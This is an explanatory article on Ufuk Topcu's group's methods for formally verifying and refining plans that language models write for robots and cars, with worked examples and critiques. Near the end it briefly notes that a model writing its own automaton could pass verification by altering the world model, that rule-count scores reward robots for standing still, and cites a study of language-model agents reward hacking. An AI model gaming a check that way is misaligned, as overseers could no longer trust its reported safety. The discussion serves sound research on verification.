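# Ufuk Topcu's work on verifiable planning with language models

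## The aim of the work and the formal methods it uses

Ufuk Topcu, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, studies how to design autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots, and how to verify that they behave as intended. As part of this research, he has worked since 2022 with Yunhao Yang, Neel Bhatt and other colleagues on checking plans generated by language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to respond to users' text. A plan here is the list of steps or the computer program that the language model writes to carry out a task. The group converts the plan into a simple mathematical machine and runs software that tests the machine against rules written in logic. When the plan breaks a rule, the group uses the failure to correct the plan, the prompt or the language model.

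The approach belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a system obeys stated rules. Topcu's early interest was control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. According to his UT Austin faculty page, he earned his doctorate in mechanical engineering at Berkeley in 2008, worked at the University of Pennsylvania before moving to Austin, and directs the Autonomous Systems Group there. He also leads UT Austin's Center for Autonomy, which brings together eight research groups.

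### The problem and the stated aims

A verification program cannot check a plan written in ordinary sentences, even one a person could judge, such as a plan for crossing a road. It needs a fixed set of situations and an exact account of what follows what. In the group's first paper on the subject, *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) pointed out that nobody can formally verify a language model's text against a user's requirements as it stands, which makes the text unfit for direct use where safety depends on correctness. They called verification "a necessary step" toward using language models safely in automated decision-making, because it allows an algorithm to catch undesirable or nonsensical output.

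In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) want a guarantee that a plan follows the rules in all possible scenarios, including edge cases. They object that testing the plan many times in a simulator covers only the executions that occur and may miss rare ones that break a rule.

The group's June 2026 paper, *VASO*, raises the same concern about robot skills, which are reusable modules for tasks such as finding an object or driving around an obstacle. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that language models have made skills easy to create but no easier to trust. A successful trial does not show how a skill will behave under untested conditions. Their examples are a ground robot that keeps moving after it has detected a person, and a quadcopter that slightly exceeds its height or speed limit. In their benchmarks,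 more than one plan in twenty violated its specification even with the best skill produced using feedback from trial runs.

Another motive is to reduce human labor. A general language model may not know the traffic rules of a particular country, and teaching it through human ratings of its answers takes a great deal of work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) proposed using a verification program to do the rating. People must still first supply the rules and the information about the system in which the plan will run.

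In May 2025, in the abstract of his talk *Foundation Models Modulo Formal Methods and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) at Sapienza University of Rome, Topcu wrote that the outputs of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, "often lack guarantees". He added that these models may fit a specialized task badly and introduce uncertainty that can compromise safety, and he proposed adapting them to the strict requirements of autonomy. In the abstract of a Georgia Tech seminar he gave the same spring, *Autonomous Systems in the Intersection of Control, Learning, and Formal Methods* (2025), he argued more generally that no single discipline can design and verify autonomous systems alone.

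His public remarks of 2026 mostly concern autonomous systems in general and go further than the papers. In an email to the student newspaper The Daily Texan for its article *Engineering researchers explore new safety systems for autonomous vehicles* (2026), he compared present safety certification to a final exam, in which a system gains approval by passing a fixed checklist of challenges. He wants evaluation to continue as systems, their surroundings and people's idea of safety change. He leads a project on this "dynamic certification", funded by the US Department of Defense, with researchers from five other universities. Levy's *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the project's goal as continually assessing and bounding risk, without declaring any system absolutely safe. David Fridovich-Keil, a colleague in Topcu's department, told The Daily Texan that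 dynamic certification remains unsolved and that even what is possible is an open question. According to the Center for Autonomy, Topcu also leads HAMLET, a project that aims to develop ways of testing and verifying autonomous systems that make ethical decisions.

In an interview for the Oden Institute's *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026), Topcu reduced certification to the question of what people currently know about a system's behavior, under what conditions, and how confidently. The method in the papers addresses the narrower question of whether a given plan obeys a given list of rules under conditions written down in advance.

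### The formal methods, with a traffic light as the example

Yang and colleagues explain part of their method with a traffic light, and a slightly larger version of the example can carry all of it. Suppose that a car stands some way back from a light, and that a language model has written this plan:

1. When the light is green, drive up to the stop line.
2. Go straight.

The rule is: always, if the light is not green, do not go straight.

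A proposition is a statement that is true or false at a given step, where a step is one tick of a clock. Here *green*, *yellow* and *red* describe the surroundings, while *drive up*, *go straight* and *stop* describe what the car does. The check can only cover what the propositions describe, so rules about pedestrians or speed can't be expressed with this list.

The **world model** is a transition system describing how the surroundings can change. It has states, permitted transitions between them, and a label on each state listing the propositions true there. A traffic light's three colors allow 2³ = 8 combinations, including one with every color off and one with green and yellow on together. In the 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues keep only the three states with exactly one color. Their light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. (The paper's text gives this order, but the list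 of transitions printed beside it runs in reverse.) In the example here, the light may also stay the same color from one step to the next.

The group builds the world model from outside sources, such as experts or operating manuals, rather than having the language model write it. A modeler who is unsure which changes are possible can permit every transition and keep all eight states. This guards against overlooking a real possibility but makes the computation much longer.

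**Controller.** The group converts the plan into a finite state automaton, a machine with finitely many states whose transitions depend on conditions and may output actions. An automaton that chooses actions from what is observed is a controller. In the notation of the 2022 and 2023 papers it is a tuple ⟨Σ, A, Q, q₀, δ⟩: the possible observations Σ, the possible actions A, the states Q, the initial state q₀, and a function δ that equals 1 for each permitted transition and 0 otherwise. The traffic-light plan yields three states:

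- In state 1, if the light is not green, the car stops and the controller stays in state 1. If the light is green, the car drives up to the line and the controller passes to state 2.
- In state 2, the car goes straight, whatever the light, and the controller passes to state 3.
- In state 3, the plan is over and the controller does nothing more.

The group's definition allows several transitions to be available at once. A controller can then have more than one permissible course of action, and a proof has to cover all of them.

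**Specification.** A specification is a rule written as a formula of linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. The logic takes the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) and adds operators for time. A formula is true or false of a run, meaning one complete, endless sequence of steps:

| Operator | Reading | True at a given step when |
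|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at that step and at every later one |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at that step or at some later one |
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at the following step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds then or later, and φ holds at every step before that |

The traffic-light rule becomes G(¬green → ¬go straight). Without the G, it would constrain only the first step. One of the rules for the ground robot in the 2026 paper is G(people_observed → X stop), which means that whenever the robot observes people, it must stop at the next step. Without the X, it would have to stop in the same step in which it observed them. Writing such formulas takes training. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) count this and the limited range of rules that the logic can express among the main weaknesses of the approach.

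The controller reacts to the light, so the two must be evaluated together, using a product automaton. Each state of the product automaton pairs a state of the light with a state of the controller. It can move from one pair to another whenever the light can make its part of the move and the controller can make its part given the current color. Three colors and three controller states give nine pairs, of which the car can reach eight. It cannot reach the pair of a red light and controller state 2, because the controller enters state 2 one step after a green light, and the light cannot change directly from green to red.

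**Model checking and counterexamples.** A model checker is a program that tests whether every run of an automaton satisfies a specification. The group mostly uses one called NuSMV. There are infinitely many runs even in this small example, since the light may stay red for any length of time, but there are only eight reachable pairs. For a rule like this one, the model checker needs only to establish whether any reachable pair breaks it. One does, and the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the specification:

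| Step | Light | Controller state | Action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | 1 | drive up | obeyed |
| 2 | yellow | 2 | go straight | broken |

The car checks the light once, drives up to the line, and then goes without checking again. Testing could easily miss this fault. If the green phase lasts thirty steps, the fault appears only when the car starts driving up in the thirtieth step, and a car that has waited through the red always starts in the first. The counterexample also shows how to repair the plan. If its second line reads "If the light is green, go straight; otherwise wait", every run obeys the rule.

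In the 2023 paper the whole test is one formula:

M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ

M is the world model, C the controller and Φ the specification. The sign ⊗ forms the product automaton, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that when the controller operates in the world the model describes, every possible run satisfies the specification. The group uses the model checker to test each specification separately, from every possible initial state.

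The traffic-light rule is a safety property, which means that any run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. Yang and colleagues define safety properties in the 2024 paper through these opening steps, called "bad prefixes", and the two steps in the table form one. The formula F(go straight), which requires the car to go straight at some point, is not a safety property, because a car that has waited for an hour may still go in the next minute. A car that never moves satisfies the traffic-light rule, so a list of specifications also needs goals like F(go straight) if it is to rule out useless plans as well as dangerous ones.

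Goals also show how much the verdict depends on the world model. In the example, the repaired controller fails F(go straight) because the model allows the light to stay red forever. If the modeler required the light to change at every step, the same controller would pass.

The phrase "all possible scenarios" in the 2024 paper covers every run of the product automaton. That is far more than any number of tests can cover, but it excludes anything the world model omits. For example, the three-state model leaves out a power cut that darkens the traffic light, while the cautious model with all eight states includes it. The authors also name other conditions. The 2023 procedure assumes that every action succeeds, so a car told to stop does stop. In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the propositions correctly match what the robot observes and does. If the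 car's software reports green when the light is red, the car drives through the red light even though the proof is still valid.

### The main papers

- **December 2022:** Yang and colleagues convert lists of steps from GPT-3 into controllers with an algorithm called GLM2FSA.
- **October 2023:** Yang and colleagues use verification results to fine-tune Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, in a paper published at the MLSys conference in 2024.
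- **2024:** Yang, Cyrus Neary and Topcu bring in models that also take images, in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*.
- **October 2024:** Yang and colleagues verify plans written as robot programs, using an algorithm called Exe2FSA, and prove when a sequence of verified plans is itself safe.
- **2025:** Bhatt, Yang and others address uncertainty in planning with such image-and-text models, in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*.
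- **October 2025:** Yang and colleagues train a classifier, RepV, to judge plans against rules in plain language.
- **2026:** Yang and others feed counterexamples back into the prompt and leave the language model unchanged, in *LAD-VF*, a paper for the robotics conference ICRA.
- **June 2026:** Yang and colleagues use counterexamples to rewrite reusable robot skills, in *VASO*.

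## Turning a plan into an automaton and checking it

GLM2FSA, the algorithm in the group's 2022 paper, automatically converts a plan into a controller, which a person can do by hand for a two-line traffic light plan. The algorithm needs only a task description, which can be as short as "cross the road".

### From numbered steps to a controller

Yang and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Their prompt consists of the words "Steps for:", the task and the number [1], so that GPT-3 continues with a numbered list. A further prompt, "Substeps for:", splits any step into smaller ones. For crossing at a traffic light, GPT-3's answer was in essence:

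1. Locate the traffic light.
2. Wait for it to turn green.
3. Look both ways.
4. Cross if no cars are coming.

GLM2FSA then passes each sentence to spaCy, an open-source library that labels every word's part of speech. A verb and its noun make up a verb phrase, such as "cross road". The parser reduces words to their base form, so "crossing" and "crossed" count as the same verb. GLM2FSA treats each phrase as an action unless a keyword such as "if" marks it as a condition. It also translates "not", "and" and "or" into logical connectives.

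Each step becomes one state of the controller. The first step supplies the initial state, and GLM2FSA adds a final state in which nothing more happens. The keywords determine the transitions:

| Wording of the step | Example | What the controller does in that state |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword | dial number | Acts and moves to the next state, whatever it observes |
| Number of another step | proceed to [1] | Moves to that step's state without acting |
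| "if" | if no car, cross | Acts and moves on when the condition holds; otherwise stays and does nothing |
| "if" with an alternative | if no car, cross; if car, stay | Takes one action or the other, each with its own next state |
| "wait" or "after" | wait for car to pass, cross | Stays and does nothing until the condition holds, then acts and moves on |
| "until" | stay until car passes | Repeats the action until the condition holds, then moves on |

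The rule for a lone "if" works for crossing a road, where someone who sees a car coming should wait, but it doesn't work for every English sentence. It would turn "If it is raining, take an umbrella" into a controller that waits until it rains.

The plan and the world model often come from different sources and use different words. If a plan contains "walk across the road" and the world model contains "cross the road", the model checker treats them as unrelated actions. GLM2FSA therefore prompts GPT-3 with every pair of phrases to check whether both "lead to the same effect". If GPT-3 answers yes, GLM2FSA replaces one phrase with the other everywhere.

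This is a weak point because the check meant to catch the language model's mistakes relies on the model's own judgment. When GPT-3 misses a synonym, a good plan may fail, and the user can investigate why. A wrong match is more dangerous. Suppose a plan contains "slow down", the rule requires "stop", and GPT-3 answers that the two have the same effect. The model checker will then prove that the car stops, although the plan only slows it down. The case studies give no error rate for GPT-3's answers.

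### Crossing the road in three rounds

To check the road-crossing plan, Yang and colleagues supplied a world model that responds to the agent's actions and has a special proposition, *goal*, for having completed the task. The specification was:

(traffic light ∧ G F(green ∧ ¬car come)) → F goal

In words, if the agent is at a traffic light, and there will always be another moment with a green light and no car, then the agent eventually reaches the goal. The G F part excludes runs in which the light stays red forever, because no plan could succeed in them.

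The prohibition on crossing on red is in the world model rather than the formula. In that model, an agent that crosses at the wrong moment enters a state it can never leave, so it never reaches the goal.

The plan failed in the first round because it lacked the action "approach pedestrian crossing", which the world model required. In the counterexample, the agent stayed in its initial state forever and never reached the crossing. The user asked GPT-3 to add the action, and GPT-3 replaced the step of locating the light with it.

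The new plan also failed, though it looked correct. The model checker found a run in which the light turns green, passing cars keep the agent waiting, and the light turns red again before the road is clear. The agent then crosses on red because the last step of the plan depends only on the cars. Yang and colleagues point out that a human could easily have missed this case too. The user told GPT-3 to make crossing depend on both the cars and the light, and the plan passed in the third round.

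Even the final controller checks the light only when the agent starts to cross. It passed verification because this check is sufficient in the world model, so the proof does not cover a light that changes while the agent is halfway across.

A second example used instructions from the internet provider Spectrum as the world model for restarting a modem and router. GPT-3's plan left out the waiting times. The plan passed the check after a user read two counterexamples and asked for a two-minute wait after each device was back on.

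### Repair by a person and automatic repair

In both examples, the model checker returned a sequence of states, and the user worked out what was missing and told GPT-3 almost exactly what to write. The examples are good evidence that counterexamples help people repair plans, but they provide little evidence about whether GPT-3 could have used the counterexamples by itself.

Yang and colleagues also describe an automatic procedure that doesn't use the content of the counterexample. When a plan fails, the algorithm prompts GPT-3 to break the steps into substeps, builds a new controller and checks it again. It repeats this until the plan passes or reaches a depth set by the user. If the plan still fails at that depth, they consider the task "unrepresentable by an automaton". That seems too strong, since GPT-3 may have written poor substeps.

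The expanded controller can be much larger than necessary, so the algorithm prunes it. Starting with the deepest layer, it replaces a group of substeps with their original step and runs the check again. It keeps the replacement if the controller still passes and restores the substeps otherwise.

One test case was crossing a road without a traffic light. The world model required the agent to look left and look right, while the original plan only had it look both ways. The substeps named the two actions separately, but they also had the agent look for cars again after reaching the other side, and it could then cross a second time. Pruning removed this flaw. Verification had apparently missed it, since pruning is meant for controllers that already pass, and the specification required only that the agent eventually reach the goal.

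All of this evidence consists of case studies with GPT-3. Two further examples, making a dentist's appointment and jointly computing a result from several parties' secret data, show only how the automaton is built. The paper reports no success rates, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. Yang lists a US patent application by the paper's four authors for an automaton-based controller built with generative language models.

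### From robot programs to automata

Computer programs are easier to translate than English because their grammar is exact. In the October 2024 version of their paper on safety-constrained planning, Yang and colleagues give a language model a list of functions from a robot's software. Some return true or false for an observation, such as pedestrian_observed(), and others trigger an action, such as stop(). The language model uses these functions to write a program for the task. The system's designer has already defined which proposition each function call stands for, so the method doesn't need a language model to identify synonyms.

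Exe2FSA, the paper's conversion algorithm, first uses a standard parser to turn the program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure. The instructions inside a loop, for example, appear below the loop. The algorithm works through the tree from the top, creates a small automaton for each structure that has a built-in rule, and links these automata in the order of the program. It can't handle structures that have no rule, so a program that uses one isn't verified, even if it is safe.

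The automaton must contain every sequence of function calls that the program can produce, because an unsafe program may pass the check if one is missing. Including sequences that the program cannot produce can at worst cause a false alarm.

The group now uses the cautious version of the world model, which keeps every combination of observations and permits every transition. The number of states doubles with each added observation and exceeds a million with twenty.

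The authors demonstrated the method on two wheeled robots, both of the Jackal type. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote two programs for an outdoor robot that had to turn right at an intersection. The rule was:

G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

The rule forbids publishing a velocity, which means sending the robot a command to move, in the step after the robot has observed a pedestrian. One program passed the check and the other failed. In the counterexample, the robot stops for a pedestrian, a second pedestrian arrives, and the robot moves off without looking again. The authors ran both programs on the robot, and the one that had failed the check did drive with a pedestrian in view.

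The second robot worked indoors and had to fetch a backpack from a lounge. The programs came from CodeBotler, a tool that writes robot programs with a language model after seeing a few examples. The robot was to ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were in the room:

G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask)

Again one program failed and one passed. In the failing case, a person takes the backpack away and answers "no" to the robot's request, and the robot asks the next person without checking that the backpack is still there. Yang and colleagues argue that trials would be unlikely to reveal this failure.

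In the two programs, as in the road-crossing plan, the agent observes something and later acts as if nothing had changed. Model checking is well suited to this kind of error because the world model allows the surroundings to change at every step. Two programs per task are too few to show how common the error is, but the paper measures compliance more broadly in its fine-tuning experiment.

### Joining verified plans

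The outdoor robot's longer drives consisted of short programs for maneuvers such as going straight, turning left and making a U-turn. Checking a whole drive would take more computation than checking its parts, so Yang and colleagues present a theorem under which verified plans remain safe when one follows another.

To join two plans, the authors take the product automaton of each and add transitions from states of the first to initial states of the second. Let L₁(q) be the propositions true in the state q where the first plan ends, and L₂(q′) those true in the state q′ where the second begins. The theorem has two conditions:

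1. Each plan satisfies the safety property.
2. If a finite run ψ has not yet broken the rule, then ψ followed by L₁(q) and L₂(q′) has not broken it either.

The theorem's conclusion is that the joined plan satisfies the safety property. The authors extend the theorem to any number of plans and write that the order does not matter.

As stated in October 2024, the theorem is false. Consider a hospital robot that must never enter a clean room after it has entered a contaminated one:

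G(enter contaminated → G ¬enter clean)

A waste plan sends the robot into the contaminated room. A delivery plan sends it into the clean room. Each plan passes, because neither visits both rooms. Exe2FSA starts every automaton in a state with no action, so the joined run is:

| Step | Plan | Action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waste | none | obeyed |
| 2 | waste | enter contaminated room | obeyed |
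| 3 | delivery | none | obeyed |
| 4 | delivery | enter clean room | broken |

The joint is between steps 2 and 3. The robot does not enter the clean room in either step, so adding these steps to a run that has obeyed the rule cannot break the rule. Both conditions of the theorem hold, but the robot breaks the rule in step 4. If it makes the delivery before collecting the waste, it obeys the rule, so the order matters.

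The proof shows that the run is safe up to the first step of the second plan, and that the remainder is safe when taken alone. The error is to infer from this that the whole run is safe. A rule that depends on earlier events can still be broken, because the delivery plan's check began with no record of the contaminated room.

The conclusion does hold for rules that relate only adjacent steps, such as the pedestrian rule. Each pair of adjacent steps in the joined run is within one of the two plans or spans the joint. The pairs within each plan have already passed model checking, so the joined plan is safe if the pair across the joint is allowed. Rules about a single step, such as the backpack rule, are even simpler to check. All seven rules in the 2024 paper are of these two types, so the mistake does not undermine the paper's robot examples.

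If a rule depends on earlier events, a designer could add the relevant history as a proposition, such as "has been in the contaminated room", and forbid entering the clean room whenever it is true. The cautious world model would allow for the proposition being true from the start, so the delivery plan would fail when checked on its own. The designer would then know, before anyone combines the plan with others, that it needs a safeguard.

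The group revised the paper in November 2025. In the new abstract, Yang and colleagues write that "any arbitrary combination of the verified programs" will satisfy the safety specifications, and they use the theorem to justify training a language model only on short programs. The counterexample above addresses the October 2024 theorem and proof, but it also shows that no version of the theorem can hold for every safety property and every combination of plans. A correct version must restrict which properties it covers or how plans are joined.

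### What a pass assumes

A pass is a proof about an automaton, so its value for a robot depends first on the accuracy of the translation. GLM2FSA produces a controller that a robot could follow directly. If the algorithm misreads a sentence, the robot will do something other than what GPT-3 wrote, but the model checker will still have checked what the robot does. With Exe2FSA, the robot runs the original program, so if the translation is faulty, the model checker has approved something other than what the robot runs. Even a faithful translation keeps only what the propositions describe. For example, the outdoor robot's automaton has the same proposition, *publish velocity*, for every speed.

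The world model must also be adequate. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues state a theorem that if the world model captures complete information from the system, whatever the model checker proves also holds when the controller runs in that system. If the information is incomplete, they write, the guarantees are "no longer valid". They suggest using trials to find out whether the world model is complete, although trials can miss rare events. Even the cautious world model of 2024 contains only the observations that the designer listed. In the right-turn demonstration, the only observation was whether a pedestrian was present, so the successful check did not cover cars. Other groups' methods have a similar limitation. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that methods for verifying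 such programs typically assume complete prior knowledge.

The 2024 method, like the 2023 procedure, assumes that actions succeed. A function such as stop() returns a signal that it has run, and the proposition *stop* records the call, but neither establishes that the wheels have stopped turning.

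## Using verification results to improve the planner

In the 2022 road-crossing example, a person repaired one plan by reading each counterexample and telling GPT-3 what to change. Since 2023, the group has also used verification results to train a language model or rewrite its prompt so that it writes better plans for later tasks.

### Training on ranked plans

Yang and colleagues call their 2023 method direct preference optimization via automated feedback. Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. People usually do the marking. Here a model checker does it:

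1. The language model writes several plans for the same task.
2. A further prompt has it reword each plan using a fixed list of propositions and actions, and GLM2FSA turns the result into a controller.
3. NuSMV checks the controller against each rule, which gives a count of satisfied rules.
4. For any two plans for the same task, the one with the higher count becomes the preferred answer.

With N tasks and m plans per task, this yields at most N × m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ten plans for one task give up to 45. Two plans with equal counts give no preference. The training loss for a pair is:

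loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = [log P(y_w | x) − log P_ref(y_w | x)] − [log P(y_l | x) − log P_ref(y_l | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred plan and y_l is the other one. P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a plan, and P_ref is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred plan gains probability relative to the other.

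A pair records only which plan satisfied more rules, so a result of 15 to 14 has the same effect as 15 to 5. Counting rules also gives each one equal weight, so a plan that ignores pedestrians but obeys every other rule ranks above a plan that breaks two minor rules.

The experiment used Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion parameters, and about 3,000 pairs from driving tasks. To save memory, Yang and colleagues kept each large matrix in the model fixed and trained two thin matrices whose product they added to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, using thin matrices of 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000 would mean training 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, but the seeds changed only the order of the data.

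After every 20 passes through the training data, the researchers had the model write new plans and checked them against 15 driving rules. The average share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to about 90%, with increases for tasks both in and outside the training data.

One task was "turn right at the traffic light". Before training, the plan was in essence:

1. Watch the traffic light.
2. If it turns green, move forward.
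3. Look left for oncoming traffic.
4. If no car is coming from the left, check for pedestrians on the right.
5. If it is safe, turn right.

In the reworded version, "if it is safe" became "if there is no pedestrian at right". The plan then broke this rule:

G(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right)

In the counterexample, the road to the left is clear when the vehicle checks it. While the vehicle waits for pedestrians, the light turns red again and a car arrives from the left. The vehicle turns in front of the car because the last step of the plan depends only on pedestrians. After training, the model wrote a plan that checks for cars and pedestrians at the same time and turns only if there are none. This plan satisfies all 15 rules. It begins by observing the traffic light and then ignores the color, but the rules allow a right turn on red when no car is coming from the left.

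The left-turn example is less reassuring because training made the plan comply with the rules but also removed a precaution they did not require. The original plan waited for a green left-turn light, then for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turned, apparently without checking the light again. It failed a rule about turning without a green left-turn light. The trained model's plan turns whenever that light is green and no longer mentions oncoming traffic. It passes because the rules require the vehicle to yield to oncoming cars only when the left-turn light is not green.

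Yang and colleagues then ran controllers from before and after training in Carla, an open-source driving simulator, and checked the recorded drives against five of the rules. After training, a larger share of drives obeyed each rule. They conclude that simulation can replace model checking as a source of feedback when no world model is available. That seems reasonable when the feedback is used to rank plans.

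### Training on plans that passed

In 2024, Yang and colleagues used a simpler procedure for plans written as robot programs. They kept only the programs that satisfied every rule and trained the language model to reproduce them. They argue that this takes fewer examples than ranking does.

Topcu and his colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 pairs of a driving task and a verified program, and the training took less than five minutes. The three rules were the outdoor robot's pedestrian rule, the same rule for cars, and a rule against calling stop() in the step after the robot observed a stop sign with no car or pedestrian present. On new driving tasks, the probability of satisfying the rules rose by over 50%, to nearly 100%.

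The researchers also tested the trained model on the indoor robot that fetches a backpack and on a robot dog that has to find a target and send a signal. With 20 programs per task, the probability rose by 30 percent on average. One caption lists the backpack rule among the training rules. If the caption is right, only the robot dog task was new to the model.

On the driving tasks, a single example program in the prompt, without any training, worked as well as the full fine-tuning. The paper recommends fine-tuning for users who cannot supply an example. But the procedure produces verified programs, and a user could paste one of those into the prompt, so the case for training is weak for these three rules.

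### Rewriting the prompt

*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) improves the prompt automatically and leaves the language model unchanged. GPT-4o writes a plan, by default one step at a time, and NuSMV checks it. The loss is the number of violated rules divided by the total, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2. A language model then criticizes the prompt based on this result, and another language model call uses the criticism to revise the prompt. This process ran for ten rounds with 20 samples each.

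The safety score is 1 minus the loss. On the test tasks, the averages were:

| Method | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the 2023 method | 0.978 |
| LAD-VF with example plans in the prompt | 0.950 |
| LAD-VF | 0.860 |
| Example plans alone | 0.800 |
| Stating the rules in the prompt | 0.013 |

LAD-VF's lead over example plans alone is about the size of its standard deviation, 0.058. The score also seems to depend on keeping the list of rules short. The text gives the number of rules as 15, but a separate comparison lists the same 0.860 score under three rules, the stated default. With ten rules the score was 0.710, up from 0.365 before optimization.

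The score of 0.013 is poor evidence that GPT-4o ignores rules in its prompt. GPT-4o itself writes the automaton here, as a NuSMV file, whereas GLM2FSA and Exe2FSA are fixed algorithms. One of the 15 rules requires the robot always to take one of its four actions, and any valid file satisfies this rule because it permits no other action. If the test used all 15 rules, a valid file would therefore score at least 1/15, or 0.067. The much lower average suggests that NuSMV could not read most of the files, or that the test left this rule out. The same approach scored 0.45 in a later test on the outdoor robot.

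Another risk is that a language model writing the automaton could pass verification by changing the world model instead of the plan, since both are in the same file. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for ordinary programs, guards against a similar trick by giving no reward to an answer that adds assumptions or alters the program. In LAD-VF's examples, GPT-4o fills in only the actions, but an automatic check that the rest of the file is unchanged would be easy to add.

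According to Yang and colleagues, LAD-VF takes half the training time of fine-tuning and less than half the samples. It also transferred better to other robots. Both methods scored 0.90 on the outdoor robot. On the indoor robot, LAD-VF scored 0.88 and fine-tuning scored 0.63, and on a robot arm they scored 0.85 and 0.75. There were only two rules for the indoor robot and one for the arm. The paper has no limitations section, but it lists probabilistic guarantees and plans that use images as future work.

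Prompt rewriting and training can also work together. In *Neurosymbolic LoRA*, Wang, Bhatt, Topcu and colleagues (2026) train the model by default and rewrite prompts for the questions it still gets wrong once training on them stops helping. The combination did better than either method alone, but the tests used general language tasks rather than verified plans.

### Plans that obey the rules by doing nothing

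A high score means little if the robot gets it by standing still. The main text of the 2023 paper lists five rules, which tell the car when to stop and when not to turn or go straight. The Carla test uses the same five rules, and a car that never moved would have scored 100% because it would have satisfied all of them.

The full list in the appendix contains three rules that demand movement:

- F(green traffic light ∨ green left-turn light) → F ¬stop
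- G(green traffic light → F ¬stop)
- G(stop sign ∧ ¬car from left ∧ ¬car from right → F ¬stop)

In a world model with traffic lights and stop signs, the parked car breaks these three rules and satisfies the other twelve, for a score of 80%. The average before training was 60%, so a parked car would have ranked well above a typical early plan. The average after training was higher than 80%, so parked cars alone cannot explain the improvement. At a roundabout with no lights or stop signs, however, the parked car scores 100%, because the three rules never apply and no rule on the list requires the car to complete its turn.

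Each of the seven 2024 rules only forbids some action, so a program that does nothing satisfies them all and would qualify as a training example. The stop-sign rule, which appears meant to prevent needless waiting, forbids only calling stop(), and a robot that has never started has no need to call it. The paper gives no figures for how often the trained model's programs completed their tasks.

LAD-VF places the parentheses differently in the first of the three movement rules, so a motionless robot satisfies it if there is at least one moment when neither light is green, as there is at the start of the sample file. The robot then breaks two of the 15 rules and scores 0.867.

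The timing in the sample files favors standing still even more. Each action depends on the observations of the previous step, but the light can change at every step. A robot that sees a green light moves forward one step later, when the light may be red. The rule forbids moving forward in any step without a green light, so every plan in this form that can move forward breaks it. Adding an X to the rule would fix this by giving the robot one step to react.

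The authors present one printed plan as satisfying every rule, but it moves forward whatever the color of the light when a car is coming the other way and no stop sign or pedestrian is present. The actual check may have used fewer rules, or the part of the file that the authors left out may exclude this case. The optimized prompt leans toward caution, because it covers stop signs, lights, pedestrians and cars but the only action it prescribes is to stop. Still, the group ran plans from LAD-VF on three real robots, which carried out their tasks, so the method does not always keep a robot from moving.

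*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a paper from outside the group, shows why the scoring matters. Language models playing simple text-based games earned high visible rewards while doing worse on hidden safety goals, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. The group's scores, by contrast, measure safety but mostly leave out task performance.

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes both safety and goal completion in the reward for training small robot planners. A plan that reaches its goal safely receives 1. A safe plan that misses the goal receives between −0.3 and −0.1, depending on how close it gets, and an executable plan that breaks a safety rule receives between −0.6 and −0.4. Standing still is therefore better than breaking a safety rule but much worse than reaching the goal safely.

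The group's own 2026 work on robot skills makes progress on the problem. Yang and colleagues include rules that demand movement, and they measure task completion separately. One rule for the ground robot is:

F(¬people_observed ∧ ¬obstacle_observed) → F ¬stop

One rule required the robot to move at some point if the way was ever clear. The model checker found that an early plan broke this rule, because the plan left its driving loop as soon as the robot saw a person or an obstacle, and the robot then stopped for good. The feedback identified the broken rule instead of only giving a count. After ten rounds of revision, the plan had the robot check for people and obstacles at every step and drive on once the way was clear. The rule is still weak, because a robot that moves once and then halts forever satisfies it. To make the robot resume every time, the rule would have to be G(¬people_observed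 ∧ ¬obstacle_observed → F ¬stop).

Across 11 rules, the improved skills reached 97.2% compliance, compared with 93.5% for the 2023 fine-tuning method and about 85% for LAD-VF. On new tasks for four of the skills, the robots completed 80% to 96% of attempts. These completion figures make the result more convincing than the earlier compliance scores alone.

### Why every new plan still needs a check

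Most of these scores are averages over rules, which can hide how many plans are safe. If every plan broke exactly one of 15 rules, the average would be 93%, but no plan would pass.

Training or a better prompt makes bad plans less likely, but the language model can still write one. A proof applies to only one controller in one world model, so even a high share of fully compliant plans doesn't guarantee that the next one will comply. If each plan independently has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that 20 plans all pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

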